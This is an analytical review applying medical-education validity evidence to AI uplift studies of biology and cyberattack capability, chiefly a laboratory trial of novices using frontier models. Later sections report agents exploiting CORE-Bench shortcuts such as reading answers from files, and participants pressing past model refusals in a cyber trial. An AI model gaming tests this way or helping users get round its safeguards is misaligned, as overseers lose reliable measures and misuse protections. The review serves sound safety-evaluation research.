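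Almost all the trainees said the feedback had prompted them to learn, and one described going back to textbooks to look up anatomy. Several valued hearing the same criticism from more than one rater. But a junior trainee found the comments too technical to use, and a senior one expected them to have very little effect. Another remembered thinking they should work on something but couldn't recall the details. Hodwitz and colleagues concluded that the test suits trainees with some basic knowledge, that beginners may need coaching to understand the comments, and that advanced trainees need harder tasks.

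The interviews also produced response-process evidence. One rater complained that the videos didn't show what trainees had struggled with as they searched for an image, and felt unable to give useful feedback. A reader who saw only the agreement between raters, which was very high (0.91), would not have known about this problem.

These findings are specific enough to improve the test, but they come from trainees' reports of their learning rather than from observation of it. The interviewer was both a rater and an author, and trainees may have been reluctant to criticize the feedback to someone involved in writing it. Two weeks was also too short to see much change in practice. Trainees' scores correlated at 0.66 with an end-of-year examination, but only 12 took it, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.89. To find out whether the feedback worked, the investigators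 would have had to give it to only some of the trainees and compare the two groups' scans of real patients several months later.

### Setting and checking a pass mark for colonoscopy

Jaensch and colleagues wanted a pass mark that would show when a beginner is ready to move from the colonoscopy simulator to supervised work with patients. Eight novices, eight doctors or nurses with intermediate experience and eight experts each performed two simulated procedures. The investigators combined the measures that separated these groups into a score:

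score = average of (% of bowel lining seen, % of time with a clear view, 100 if the small bowel is entered or 0 if not) / minutes taken to reach the far end of the large bowel

The contrasting groups' method put the pass mark at 17.1, between novices and intermediates. At that mark, one novice passed, and one intermediate and one expert failed. The investigators then added safety rules that failed examinees if they perforated the bowel, didn't reach its far end, or put hazardous tension on its wall more than once in a procedure. Under these rules, two more intermediates and two more experts failed. Three of the eight experts therefore failed a test designed for beginners, although all eight had done at least 800 real colonoscopies.

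Checking who passed and failed exposed a problem that the average scores didn't show. If experts are competent, a test that fails three out of eight of them is rejecting people it should accept, though with so few experts the true failure rate could be anything from about 9% to 76%. The tension rule caused most of these failures. An expert panel had chosen the rule's threshold by discussion, and nobody measures hazardous tension in real colonoscopies, so the investigators couldn't check whether the experts who failed had been careless or the rule was too strict.

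Under the scoring formula, an examinee who sees the entire bowel lining, always has a clear view and enters the small bowel scores 100 divided by the number of minutes she takes to get to the far end. She can reach 17.1 on a procedure only if she gets there within about 5 minutes 50 seconds, however thorough she is. The investigators included speed because it separates beginners from experienced doctors, but that doesn't show that a careful beginner who takes seven minutes is unready for supervised work.

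The investigators set the pass mark and checked it on the same 24 people, which tends to make a mark look better than it is. They describe the tool as valid and reliable, but acknowledge that there is no evidence that passing on the simulator means a trainee is ready for patients, a gap that bears directly on the decision they had in mind. Finding out would require following new trainees with different scores into their first supervised procedures.

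### Explanations for the scarcity

The reviewers who counted validity evidence read published articles and didn't ask investigators why they had left evidence out. Their explanations for the missing evidence are therefore mostly inferences, and each explains why some kinds are missing better than it explains others.

Cook and colleagues suspect that many authors had never heard of the five-source framework. The two researchers who proposed the 2016 classification of consequences give a similar explanation, that response process and consequences have no counterpart in the older division into content, criterion and construct validity, but they acknowledge that nobody fully knows the cause. Hodwitz and colleagues suggest that investigators lack worked examples. Few studies cite the framework, which is consistent with these explanations. But many of the physical therapy investigators whose work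 Tappan and colleagues reviewed collected response-process evidence without using a modern framework, so ignorance of the categories doesn't stop people from collecting the evidence. Such ignorance explains the scarcity of outcome evidence even less well, because researchers using the older scheme already knew that a test's scores should predict performance on the job.

Cost and access better explain why outcome evidence is scarce. The SONAR investigators worked in a large health system with a central store of patient records, yet they got usable data on only 38 of the 180 physicians they had invited. Most investigators probably have less access to such records.

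Small samples are a good reason not to study rare complications, but a poor reason never to watch trainees work with patients. A study needs about 28 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.51, the pooled figure for what clinicians do at work, and the median study in Cook's detailed review had 32. Detecting the pooled correlation of 0.24 with patient outcomes takes about 134 people. A trial of consequences for patients would need about 3,800 procedures in each group to detect a fall in complications from 3% to 2%, and more if each trainee performs many of them.

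None of these obstacles explains the lack of response-process evidence about raters. In Cook's detailed review, 117 studies measured agreement between raters, but only 13 had response-process evidence of any kind. More than 100 teams had the ratings they needed to find the items with poor agreement. Some had scored live and had no video to review, but they could still have asked the raters about those items. Perhaps journals didn't require this evidence, or investigators saw no reason to look further once they had a respectable coefficient, but these reviews tested neither explanation.

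Consequences evidence is slow to collect because a programme has to use a test for some time before anyone can study the test's effects. The 2016 classification allows developers to collect cheaper kinds of evidence first and turn to consequences if the results are favourable, much as the SONAR investigators plan to do. This works only if someone returns to the test later, and because most validation studies in the field introduce a new instrument, it is often unclear who would do the second study.

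## How does a large laboratory trial of AI assistance fare against the five sources?

Unlike most simulation researchers, investigators who run human uplift studies can randomize participants. Consultants differ from residents in many ways besides surgical skill, but two randomized groups differ only by chance until one receives the AI system. If that group then does clearly better, access to AI is probably the reason.

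*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* distinguishes internal validity, which concerns what caused a difference in scores, from construct validity, which concerns what the scores mean. Suppose participants average 60% on a written quiz about laboratory methods with access to a chatbot, and 40% without it. A well-run trial would support the claim that the chatbot caused the difference. It would not show whether the participants could carry out the methods at a bench, or whether people who could do so would be able to cause harm.

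### The five sources in an uplift study

*Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) adapts each of the five sources to AI systems that mark written answers. For response process, for example, experts would review unusual answers and the scores the system gave them. The sources need to be adapted differently for an uplift study, because the AI helps the examinee instead of replacing the examiner.

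| Source | Question for an uplift study | Example of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Do the tasks and success criteria represent the harmful activity of concern? | Specialists compare the tasks with the stages of that activity |
| Response process | Do participants work with or without AI as the study assumes, and do assessors judge the right thing? | Chat logs, checks on the control group, interviews with assessors |
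| Internal structure | Would the results be similar with other tasks, samples or assessors? | Agreement between assessors; whether people who succeed at one task tend to succeed at others |
| Relations with other variables | Do scores vary with skill as expected, and do they go with ability outside the study? | Trained biologists attempt the same tasks; participants go on to a longer and more realistic project |
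| Consequences | What follows when developers or governments act on the result? | A record of which safeguards changed and whether the change was justified |

Outcome evidence is much harder to get in studies of AI uplift than in surgery. A hospital can compare a surgeon's simulator score with the results of hundreds of operations, but nobody can ethically ask participants to make a weapon, and real attackers are too few to study. Investigators can substitute a harmless project, but then they have to show that it resembles the harmful activity, so content evidence matters more than it does for a suturing test.

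### Judging a system instead of a person

Several of the sources require different evidence for an uplift study than for a suturing test, because the study supports a decision about an AI system rather than about one trainee.

The construct in an uplift study is what people can achieve with the AI system. Participants don't need to understand what they are doing, because a malicious user would have the same help. In an examination, that help would be cheating, since a trainee who ties a knot by following instructions on a screen hasn't shown that she can suture. *Principles and Guidelines* warns that AI can also change the task itself, and that fluent or lengthy text can raise scores without any gain in ability. This risk is serious when assessors mark written plans, but much smaller when participants have to hand in living cells.

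Reliability also matters in a different way. A hospital needs scores that distinguish one resident from another, but an uplift study compares group averages, in which many individual errors cancel out. With a pass-or-fail outcome they don't cancel completely. Suppose that assessors pass a share *s* of the participants who truly succeeded and, by mistake, a share *f* of those who didn't. If the true success rate is *p*, the observed rate is

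observed rate = f + (s − f)p

The observed difference between the groups is therefore the true difference multiplied by (*s* − *f*). If the true success rates are 5% without AI and 10% with it, and *s* is 0.90 and *f* is 0.03, the observed rates are about 7.4% and 11.7%. AI doubles the true rate, but the observed rate is only about 60% higher. When few people succeed, a small number of false passes can hide much of the effect.

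An uplift study also involves two kinds of pass mark. The first determines whether a participant's work counts as a success, and the second is the amount of uplift at which a developer or a government would act on the system. Investigators can define the first carefully and still leave the second undefined.

Finally, an AI product may change more in two months than a surgeon's skill is likely to, so evidence about one model may be of little use for judging its successor.

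### The trial and its results

The trial by Hong and colleagues is the largest to study these questions in a physical laboratory. Active Site, a nonprofit research organisation, ran it in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. All of them received safety training and a four-hour introduction to large language models before randomisation. They then received only objectives, and had to work out for themselves which procedures, equipment and materials to use.

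The control group could use the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. This group gained access to two newer models in the last weeks of the study.

The trial had five tasks: a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. Before the participants started, Hong and colleagues registered their primary outcome as success at all three middle tasks, which they call the core sequence. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* explains that somebody who failed any one of these three would be unable to construct a virus. Blinded staff assessed the samples.

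| Outcome | Success with AI (77 people) | Success without AI (76 people) | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| DNA assembly | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

Four people with AI and five without it completed the core sequence. The interval around the ratio of the two success rates is consistent with AI cutting the rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. After seeing how few people had succeeded, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model that combined all five tasks. They estimated that the success rate on a typical task of this kind was 1.42 times as high with AI as without it, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

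The researchers also divided the four later tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Participants could reach a late step only by completing the earlier ones, so a group that starts ahead tends to stay ahead, and the 21 results are much weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be. In a model that accounts for the order of the steps, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

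### Coding the trial

The coding below uses the strict rule from earlier reviews of simulation, which credits data but not precautions such as blinding. The coding separates participants from assessors, and outcome evidence from other relations, because the trial does well on one item in each pair and badly on the other.

| Source | Coding | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Present | The tasks follow the main stages of making a virus; outside experts advised on the design |
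| Response process, participants | Present | Usage logs, chat transcripts, surveys, and a check on AI use in the control group |
| Response process, assessors | Absent | Blinding and fixed criteria, but no data on how assessors applied them |
| Internal structure | Partial | Several tasks per person, but no agreement between assessors and no repeat measurements |
| Relations with participants' traits | Partial | Links with reasoning and experience for one task; no expert comparison group |
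| Outcome evidence | Absent | No comparison with performance outside the trial |
| Consequences | Partial | Staff results informed one pass mark; no study of decisions based on the trial |

The trial has evidence from at least four of the five sources, by a simple count like the one Cook and colleagues used. The simulation studies in their detailed review had evidence from an average of two and a half sources.

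### The tasks and how participants approached them

The content evidence is good for the laboratory skills and weaker for the larger project they would serve. Specialists in virology, biosecurity and national security advised on the design, and the investigators piloted the tasks. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, gave participants separate tasks instead of one continuous project, and simplified some of the work, particularly DNA assembly. Active Site adds that the virus in the trial is generally easier to make than influenza. Because of this construct underrepresentation, success in the trial doesn't show that someone could complete the whole project alone.

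Other features made the trial harder than real life would be for a determined person. Participants had eight weeks, couldn't study the subject at home, and couldn't ask anybody for advice, even on an internet forum. It is also unclear how the omissions affect the estimate of uplift, because AI might help most with the parts that Hong and colleagues left out, such as planning and ordering supplies, or not help with them at all.

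The trial reports response-process evidence on its participants of a kind that Cook's review did not find in 217 simulation studies. People in the AI group sent an average of 23 prompts a day and made fewer internet searches than the control group. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse. Between the second week and the eighth, the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while the AI group came to think less of it.

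The chat transcripts help explain the pattern in the results. In cell culture, participants obtained usable step-by-step instructions. In DNA assembly, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Records of participants' requests fit this account, because the AI group asked for materials sooner but was no quicker to ask for the correct ones. The success rates alone don't show whether AI failed at DNA assembly because it gave bad advice or because people hadn't used it. Hong and colleagues don't report how often the models gave bad advice, so a reader can't judge how much of the failure it explains.

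*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests of AI models, points out that participants in uplift studies who aren't supposed to have AI can use a commercial chatbot after hours. Hong and colleagues asked the 76 people in their control group whether they had done this. Of these, 65 said never, two said once, two said occasionally, and seven didn't answer. Leaving out the four who admitted it changed none of the conclusions. This is evidence that chatbot use in the control group didn't affect the conclusions, although people may not admit to breaking a rule.

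*STREAM (ChemBio)* lists two further risks. The first is that participants share information with each other. The two groups worked in separate rooms, but Hong and colleagues report no check on sharing. The second is that incentives may dramatically affect performance. Participants earned an hourly wage and a bonus for completing the study protocol, a weaker motive than wanting to cause harm.

No comparable evidence exists about the assessors. This is less worrying than it would be in surgery, where a surgeon who rates "tissue handling" has far more room to reward the wrong thing. The assessors in this trial had little to judge, because machines counted the cells and read the DNA, and staff checked the figures that participants submitted.

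### Patterns in the scores

Hong and colleagues don't report how well assessors agreed, or how often measuring the same sample again would have changed a fail to a pass. Unlimited attempts make the second omission more important. If a failing sample had a 3% chance of passing through measurement error, a participant who submitted five such samples would have a 14% chance of passing at least once. The actual error rate may well be lower, and the cell-culture task guarded against such errors by requiring three good results in a row.

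The published results contain some favourable evidence on internal structure, although Hong and colleagues don't present it as such. Among the 128 participants who attended enough sessions to count as having followed the protocol, 26 succeeded at DNA assembly and 22 at virus production. If success at one were unrelated to success at the other, about four people would have managed both. At least nine did, since nine completed the core sequence. People who did well on one task therefore tended to do well on another, as they should if the tasks draw on a common ability. Statistical models that allowed for differences between participants also predicted the results much better than those that didn't.

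One result doesn't fit. Each task had an intermediate milestone, a less demanding criterion meant to show partial progress. In virus production, 18% of the AI group met the criterion for success but only 13% reached the milestone. At least four people therefore succeeded without reaching the milestone, so it was evidently not a step toward success for everyone. The two criteria measured different properties of the sample, and Hong and colleagues lowered the success criterion after the study.

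This affects the count of 21 steps out of 22. For virus production, the list of steps uses a lower level than the original milestone did. Ten people in each group reached the original milestone, which Hong and colleagues had registered in advance.

### Experience, reasoning and the missing experts

Hong and colleagues tested whether participants' characteristics were associated with success at cell culture, the only task with enough successes to analyse. Prior biology experience showed no clear association. Each standard deviation of extra experience multiplied the odds of success by 1.02 (95% interval 0.72 to 1.43). In a surgical study, a score unrelated to experience would cast doubt on the score's validity. In this trial, however, nobody had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory practice, so there was little experience to compare.

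Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a standard test of non-verbal reasoning had 1.91 times the odds of success (1.24 to 2.94). One would expect this link, because the task required people to find a method on their own. However, the investigators gave the reasoning test at the end of the study, and only 127 people took it, which leaves out most of those who had dropped out.

Heavier use of AI didn't clearly predict success within the AI group. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple link between more AI use and better results. But people who were stuck may have asked the AI more questions, which could hide a real benefit.

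The trial had no expert comparison group, which would have been useful because experts might have struggled too. About 6% of the novices completed the core sequence. If nearly all trained biologists could complete it under the same conditions, the low rate would reflect the novices' lack of skill. If only half could, the conditions of the trial would account for much of the difficulty, and novices would still fail half the time even if an AI system gave them an expert's full ability.

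Something like this happened with the pass mark for virus production, which Hong and colleagues had set at a level that turned out to be unsuitable for the small quantities of material they supplied. After the study, they cut it to a fifth of the original and matched the new level to their own staff's results. They made the change before they knew which participants had used AI, so they couldn't have picked a level to favour either group. But having experts attempt the full set of tasks beforehand would probably have exposed the problem in time to fix it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a study of computer-based tasks, had expert results for comparison on four of its benchmarks.

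### Decisions based on the result

Hong and colleagues didn't study what anyone decided because of their trial. The closest work is a companion survey by Parry, Williams and colleagues, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, which asked 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the outcome. The median forecast was that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the control group would complete the core sequence. The virologists were the least accurate, with medians of 40% and 30%.

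Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the real figures and again estimated the risk that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. Twenty-six lowered their earlier estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Seeing one another's forecasts may have caused some of that change. The revised estimates also show only a change in belief, not an action such as releasing a model or removing a safeguard.

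Most forecasters also thought that success at the trial's tasks would correlate strongly with success at a complete virus-building procedure lasting several months. This is expert opinion about the tasks' relevance, so it counts as content evidence. Outcome evidence would require people to attempt the longer procedure.

One of the trial's senior authors discusses its use in policy in a post for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The author says developers usually have a few days to a few weeks between the end of a model's training and its planned release. A trial like this one takes far longer, so it can't inform the release of the models it tests. Four new frontier models came out while this one was running. The author proposes running such trials about every six months to check whether the cheaper benchmarks that developers use for each release can be trusted.

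Using the trial to validate benchmarks would give it a different purpose from the one most readers assume. That purpose is demanding, because investigators would need to know whether models with higher benchmark scores produce more uplift, and a single trial of one generation of models can't show that. The post also concedes that the plan works only if a developer can tighten safeguards after release. Nobody can withdraw a model once its weights, the numbers that make it work, are public.

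Staffing is apparently a bigger obstacle than money, since four people had to work on the trial full time for more than a year. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks.

None of these publications sets a pass mark for the AI system itself. Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much novice uplift would be meaningful, and the METR post urges companies to think in advance about which results should trigger safeguards. In the survey, forecasters' median estimate of outbreak risk rose to 0.7% when they imagined a new trial in which 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without it. A developer could use such an estimate as a rough guide to setting a threshold.

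### Novices or experts

The most serious objection to the trial is that it studied novices, while the worst biological attacks and attempts of recent decades involved trained people. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo put a graduate-trained biologist in charge of its biological weapons programme, and the FBI concluded that a senior American biodefence researcher had sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Someone with partial training may need help with only one or two obstacles, and can tell good advice from bad. Hong and colleagues themselves suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to notice a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question. If so, AI will help skilled people first, and a policy triggered only by novices' success would come too late.

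The case for studying novices rests partly on how many of them there are. In a hypothetical country of 100 million adults, 100,000 have advanced laboratory training. If one person in a million in each group wants to cause mass harm, there are about 100 such novices and 0.1 such experts. The risk that AI adds in each group is the number of such people multiplied by the increase in their chance of success. For the added risk to be equal, AI would have to raise the experts' chance by 1,000 times as many percentage points as the novices'.

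This invented example is not a conclusive argument for trials like this one, because it also shows that a very small effect on novices could matter. No laboratory trial could detect an increase of 0.01 percentage points among novices, yet in the example it would add as much risk as an increase of 10 points among experts. The example also assumes that ill intent is equally common in both groups, which is a guess. And a group's average is a poor guide to how its most capable members would perform, and they are the most likely to succeed.

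Testing novices also showed how much an untrained person can do with the internet alone, which is the kind of baseline any later claim about uplift needs. Specialists had disagreed on this question. Before the trial, the virologists' median forecast for the internet-only group was 30%, but the true figure was below 7%. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the control group taught themselves.

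Both sides can be right if the choice of participants depends on the intended interpretation, just as the lumbar puncture checklist suits some decisions and not others. The trial supports claims about people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, who used mid-2025 models after four hours of training. It gives little support to claims about graduate students or teams. The METR post likewise describes the trial as directly addressing a single threat, a novice who uses AI to do laboratory work that would otherwise be out of reach.

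The post also warns that such a trial may misjudge even that threat. A result from soon after a model's release could underestimate what the model eventually allows people to do, because participants may be slow to learn to use it well and other developers may take months to build tools that make it more useful.

Studies of experts would be harder to run because expert teams are difficult to recruit and research on dangerous subjects needs closer oversight. Success would also be harder to define. The novices attempted established procedures, for which investigators can specify in advance what a good sample is. No such standard exists for an expert team working on something new, so assessors would have to judge the quality of the work. Investigators would then need evidence about the assessors, which Hong and colleagues could largely do without.

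## Do other uplift studies leave the same gaps?

Other uplift studies leave mostly the same gaps. Like the trial by Hong and colleagues, they record in some detail how participants used AI but report little about whether scores correlate with ability outside the study or what decisions followed. Evidence on scoring and reliability is also limited, and few studies include the comparisons with experts that dominate the medical literature.

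This answer is based on a handful of studies, so it doesn't show how common each gap is among uplift studies in general. No systematic review appears to have sorted the evidence in uplift studies by the five sources of validity evidence. The closest work is the interview study by Paskov and colleagues, which groups the problems practitioners described under construct, internal and external validity but doesn't count the evidence each study reported.

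RAND and OpenAI published the first widely discussed trials in early 2024. Participants planned biological attacks or answered questions about them in writing, and neither organisation found a statistically significant gain from the models of the time. Those models are long obsolete, but the choice of written tasks had more lasting influence. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) objects that describing a dangerous procedure is very different from carrying it out.

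### Four more studies under the strict rule

The four studies coded below cover computer-based biology, laboratory biology, scientific computing and cybersecurity.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* had 57 participants and eight sets of biology tasks, the longest of which allowed 13 hours. Ten participants without a science background answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. The other 47, who had technical training and could program, were randomly assigned to work either with AI or without it, usually on a single task.

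Romero-Severson and colleagues ran their pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. Five used the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1 model.

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, studied work unrelated to misuse. Five of the authors tried to reproduce results from 20 published papers by running the original code. They worked alone in half of their 50 sessions and in the other half used an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of computer actions by itself. The study grew out of CORE-Bench, a set of test tasks on which the best agents already score close to 100%.

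The cybersecurity study, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), is a trial that RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute. The researchers asked 157 people to complete three simulated multi-stage attacks and gave half of the participants access to AI. The coding is based on RAND's published summary, and "unclear" means the summary doesn't include the relevant information.

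| Evidence | *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* | Romero-Severson and colleagues | Nadgir and colleagues | Aguirre and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Partial: varied tasks, but taken from existing tests | Partial: a technician tried the task first; the case for realism is only argued | Present: real papers, drawn from two lists | Partial: whole attacks, but on undefended targets |
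| Response process, participants | Present: chat logs, notes, interim answers | Present: staff watched everyone | Present: session logs, questionnaires | Partial: data on refusals by the AI |
| Response process, assessors | Partial: found one scoring fault | Absent, but a machine did the measuring | Absent: no verified answers to score against | Unclear |
| Internal structure | Partial: gains on seven of eight sets; no reliability figure | Absent: only people who failed tried again | Partial: two or three people per paper; no measure of consistency | Unclear |
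| Relations with participants' traits | Present: experts took four of the tests | Absent: novices only | Absent: five similar researchers | Partial: gains compared by skill level |
| Outcome evidence | Absent | Absent, though the work was physical | Absent, though the tasks were real work | Unclear |
| Consequences | Absent | Absent | Absent | Unclear |

The clearest difference from medicine is that all four studies have at least some response-process evidence on participants. This is probably largely because the evidence is convenient to collect, which is also why expert–novice comparisons are popular. A chat system can save every message automatically, whereas a surgical educator has to ask trainees to talk while they operate.

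### What the records of participants show

The records are useful because they show what a score measures. Nadgir and colleagues estimate that reproducing a paper without the agent took 2.11 times as long as with it. Their logs and questionnaires show that the agent did all the work in 19 of the 25 assisted sessions, apart from two set-up steps that the researchers had kept for themselves. The study therefore mostly compares a person's speed with an agent's. It provides less evidence about how people work with AI, although Nadgir and colleagues present it as a study of collaboration.

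The work at Los Alamos turned up problems that a count of successes would not show. In an early version of the set-up, participants could talk to the model and show it video. Observers noticed that the model often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. Participants also found the video and audio distracting and went back to text. With o1 the invented buttons seem to have gone away, but participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

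The records in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* are the most extensive, and the least certain. Participants submitted their best answer and their confidence in it every half hour, and wrote about what had helped them. A language model then coded these notes for 21 features, without being told who had used AI. By its count, 83% of the AI group tried to verify what the models told them, and 81% asked for direct answers to important questions. (The percentages fit a total of 77, which is more than the number of participants, so they probably count a person once for each set of tasks.)

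The coding needs its own response-process evidence. It flagged refusals by an AI model for 25% of the AI group and 22% of the control group, which had no AI, so the code was apparently picking up something other than refusals. This makes it hard to rely on the study's most alarming figure, that 90% of the AI group gave no indication of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Participants' silence about difficulty is also weak evidence that they had none.

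Participants in the RAND cyber trial did run into safeguards. Half of those with AI access had a request refused, and 40% of the people refused needed three or more follow-up messages. The two studies offered some of the same models, but they covered different topics and counted different things, so both studies' figures could be right.

### Description or hypothesis testing

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that uplift studies should aim for rich description instead of formal hypothesis testing, because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation and the outcome is too hard to measure.

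On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed the task, compared with one of the five without it. With groups this small, the difference would have to be at least four people to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance. The results after a second attempt are unclear because the paper reports three successes in the control group overall, but only two in its account of the individual attempts. Specialists also helped anyone who was stuck, so their help may have contributed to successes in either group.

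But such variation averages out in a large enough randomized trial, so the argument is good against testing hypotheses on ten people but poor against testing them on several hundred. Description also can't replace the comparison, because an observer who sees a participant follow the model's advice and succeed doesn't know whether she would have found the same advice on the internet. Romero-Severson and colleagues are persuasive, however, about the value of knowing the mechanism, since even a trial with 153 people, like that of Hong and colleagues, can end with nine successes and a very wide interval.

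They also advise investigators to choose a task that few or none of the control group can complete, so that AI has room to make a difference. The advice is sensible, but a task can also be too hard. Nearly everyone in the RAND cyber trial failed the harder attacks with or without AI, so those attacks could provide almost no evidence about uplift.

### Faults in scoring

Most of the tests in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* have an answer key, so assessors' judgement matters less than it does in surgery. But in one part of the longest task, the instructions for human participants left out a section worth three of the ten scoring criteria, so the investigators scored people on the remaining seven. They had also given everyone the published paper the task was based on, so nobody needed to search for it. This was the only one of the eight test sets on which the AI group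 didn't outscore the control group (53% against 58%).

Looked-up answers could also have affected the study's evidence that people can add to what the models know. The best model working alone beat the novices who used AI on most of the tests, but on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, the novices with AI scored 28% and the best model 21%. The investigators suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially useful on open-ended questions. However, some of the exam's questions were online in full, and a few participants found them. The investigators stopped collecting data on the exam early, but they don't show that the 28% was free of looked-up answers.

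Nadgir and colleagues acknowledge a larger gap in their study. They measured how long a reproduction took but had no independent way to tell whether it was right. If the agent made people faster but more careless, the study would detect only the gain in speed. The estimate is probably too low in one respect, because five of the 25 unassisted sessions hit the three-hour limit and no assisted session did. The participants were also authors who knew which condition they were in and may have expected the agent to help.

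The same paper contains an unusually good example of response-process evidence about a test for AI systems. When the investigators read the logs of agents attempting the 45 original CORE-Bench tasks, they found errors in 15 tasks, such as wrong answer keys, and shortcuts in 20. In some cases an agent could read the answer from an existing file without running any code. A high score earned this way, like a high "tissue handling" mark for a fast surgeon, may not reflect the skill the test is meant to measure. The investigators explain that weaker agents had rarely got far enough to expose these faults, so the evidence emerged only after the test had been in use for some time.

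Three studies have been published in full, and none of them reports how reproducible a participant's score is. This makes an apparent difference between types of user hard to interpret.

### Experts as a yardstick

In medicine, investigators compare experts with novices to argue that a test measures skill. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* includes the data needed for the same argument. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory experiments, experts with internet access but no AI scored 22%, and novices under the same conditions scored 5%. On a similar test about human pathogens, experts scored 31% and novices 10%. Experts should outscore novices if the tests measure skill, but Cook's objection about confounding applies here too.

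The investigators instead used the experts' scores to gauge the size of the novices' gain. Novices with AI scored 28% and 41% on these two tests, higher than the experts, and beat them on three of the four tests that experts took. On the fourth, a test of molecular biology methods, the experts led by 33% to 25%. The investigators conclude that AI substantially uplifts novices on tasks that only trained practitioners could previously do.

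The expert–novice comparison is uneven because experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and novices had up to 90. Even with equal time, it would show at most that scores go with expertise among people who have no AI. That link may no longer hold once participants can get answers from a model. Similarly, an arithmetic test separates accountants from schoolchildren quite well, but a child who outscores the accountants by using a calculator still can't audit a company.

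An expert baseline therefore needs more support in an uplift study than in a validation study. Researchers can conclude that novices with AI have reached expert level in any practical sense only if they know that a high score obtained with AI goes with the same practical ability as a high score obtained without it. Showing this requires outcome evidence, which none of these studies has.

The RAND trial compared how much AI helped novices and technically trained people, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues call this limited evidence that AI levels out differences in skill, but even that evidence is very limited. If novices were half the sample, with about 39 of them in each arm of the trial, the 95% interval around their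 gain would extend roughly 20 points either way. The technical participants may also have had less room to improve on that attack.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of threats and safeguards, suggests the opposite for biology. People with some university training may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. This conjecture is plausible and fits what Hong and colleagues suspected about their own novices, but the studies coded here don't test it.

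Only one of the four studies used experts, so the expert comparison isn't routine evidence here as it is in medicine. The comparison between the AI group and the control group is used instead. Every trial produces it without extra data, and readers can easily mistake a large difference for proof that the outcome measure was valid. But a test that rewards copying from a chatbot would also produce a very large difference.

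### Gains on a screen and at the bench

The computer-based and laboratory results look very different. Across all eight sets of tasks, AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds (right answers for every wrong one). Accuracy itself rose to about three and a half times its original level. In the laboratory, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, and they found no gain on the core sequence.

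Assuming 5% accuracy without AI puts the two results on the same scale. The odds ratio's interval of 2.63 to 6.87 then corresponds to accuracy 2.4 to 5.3 times as high with AI. The laboratory interval was 0.74 to 2.62. By a rough calculation, the computer-based gain is about 2.5 times the laboratory gain (95% interval 1.2 to 5.3), so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

However, a ratio makes AI look most powerful where hardly anyone succeeds without it. In percentage points, the computer-based gain was about 12 or 13. The gain in cell culture, the easiest of the main laboratory tasks, was similar at 13.5 points (from 55.3% to 68.8%), although that gain could have been due to chance.

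*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* interprets the two results as evidence that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. The cyber trial is a reason to doubt that explanation, because the gains in completing a whole attack were generally not statistically significant even though everything in the trial happened on a computer.

How participants earn points may matter more than whether they work on a screen. On a written test, they can submit the model's answer. Novices with AI scored 41.3% on the test about human pathogens, and the models working alone averaged 41.1%, as one would expect if the novices had simply submitted the models' answers. In the laboratory and in a simulated attack, participants have to turn advice into a series of actions, and one failure can stop them.

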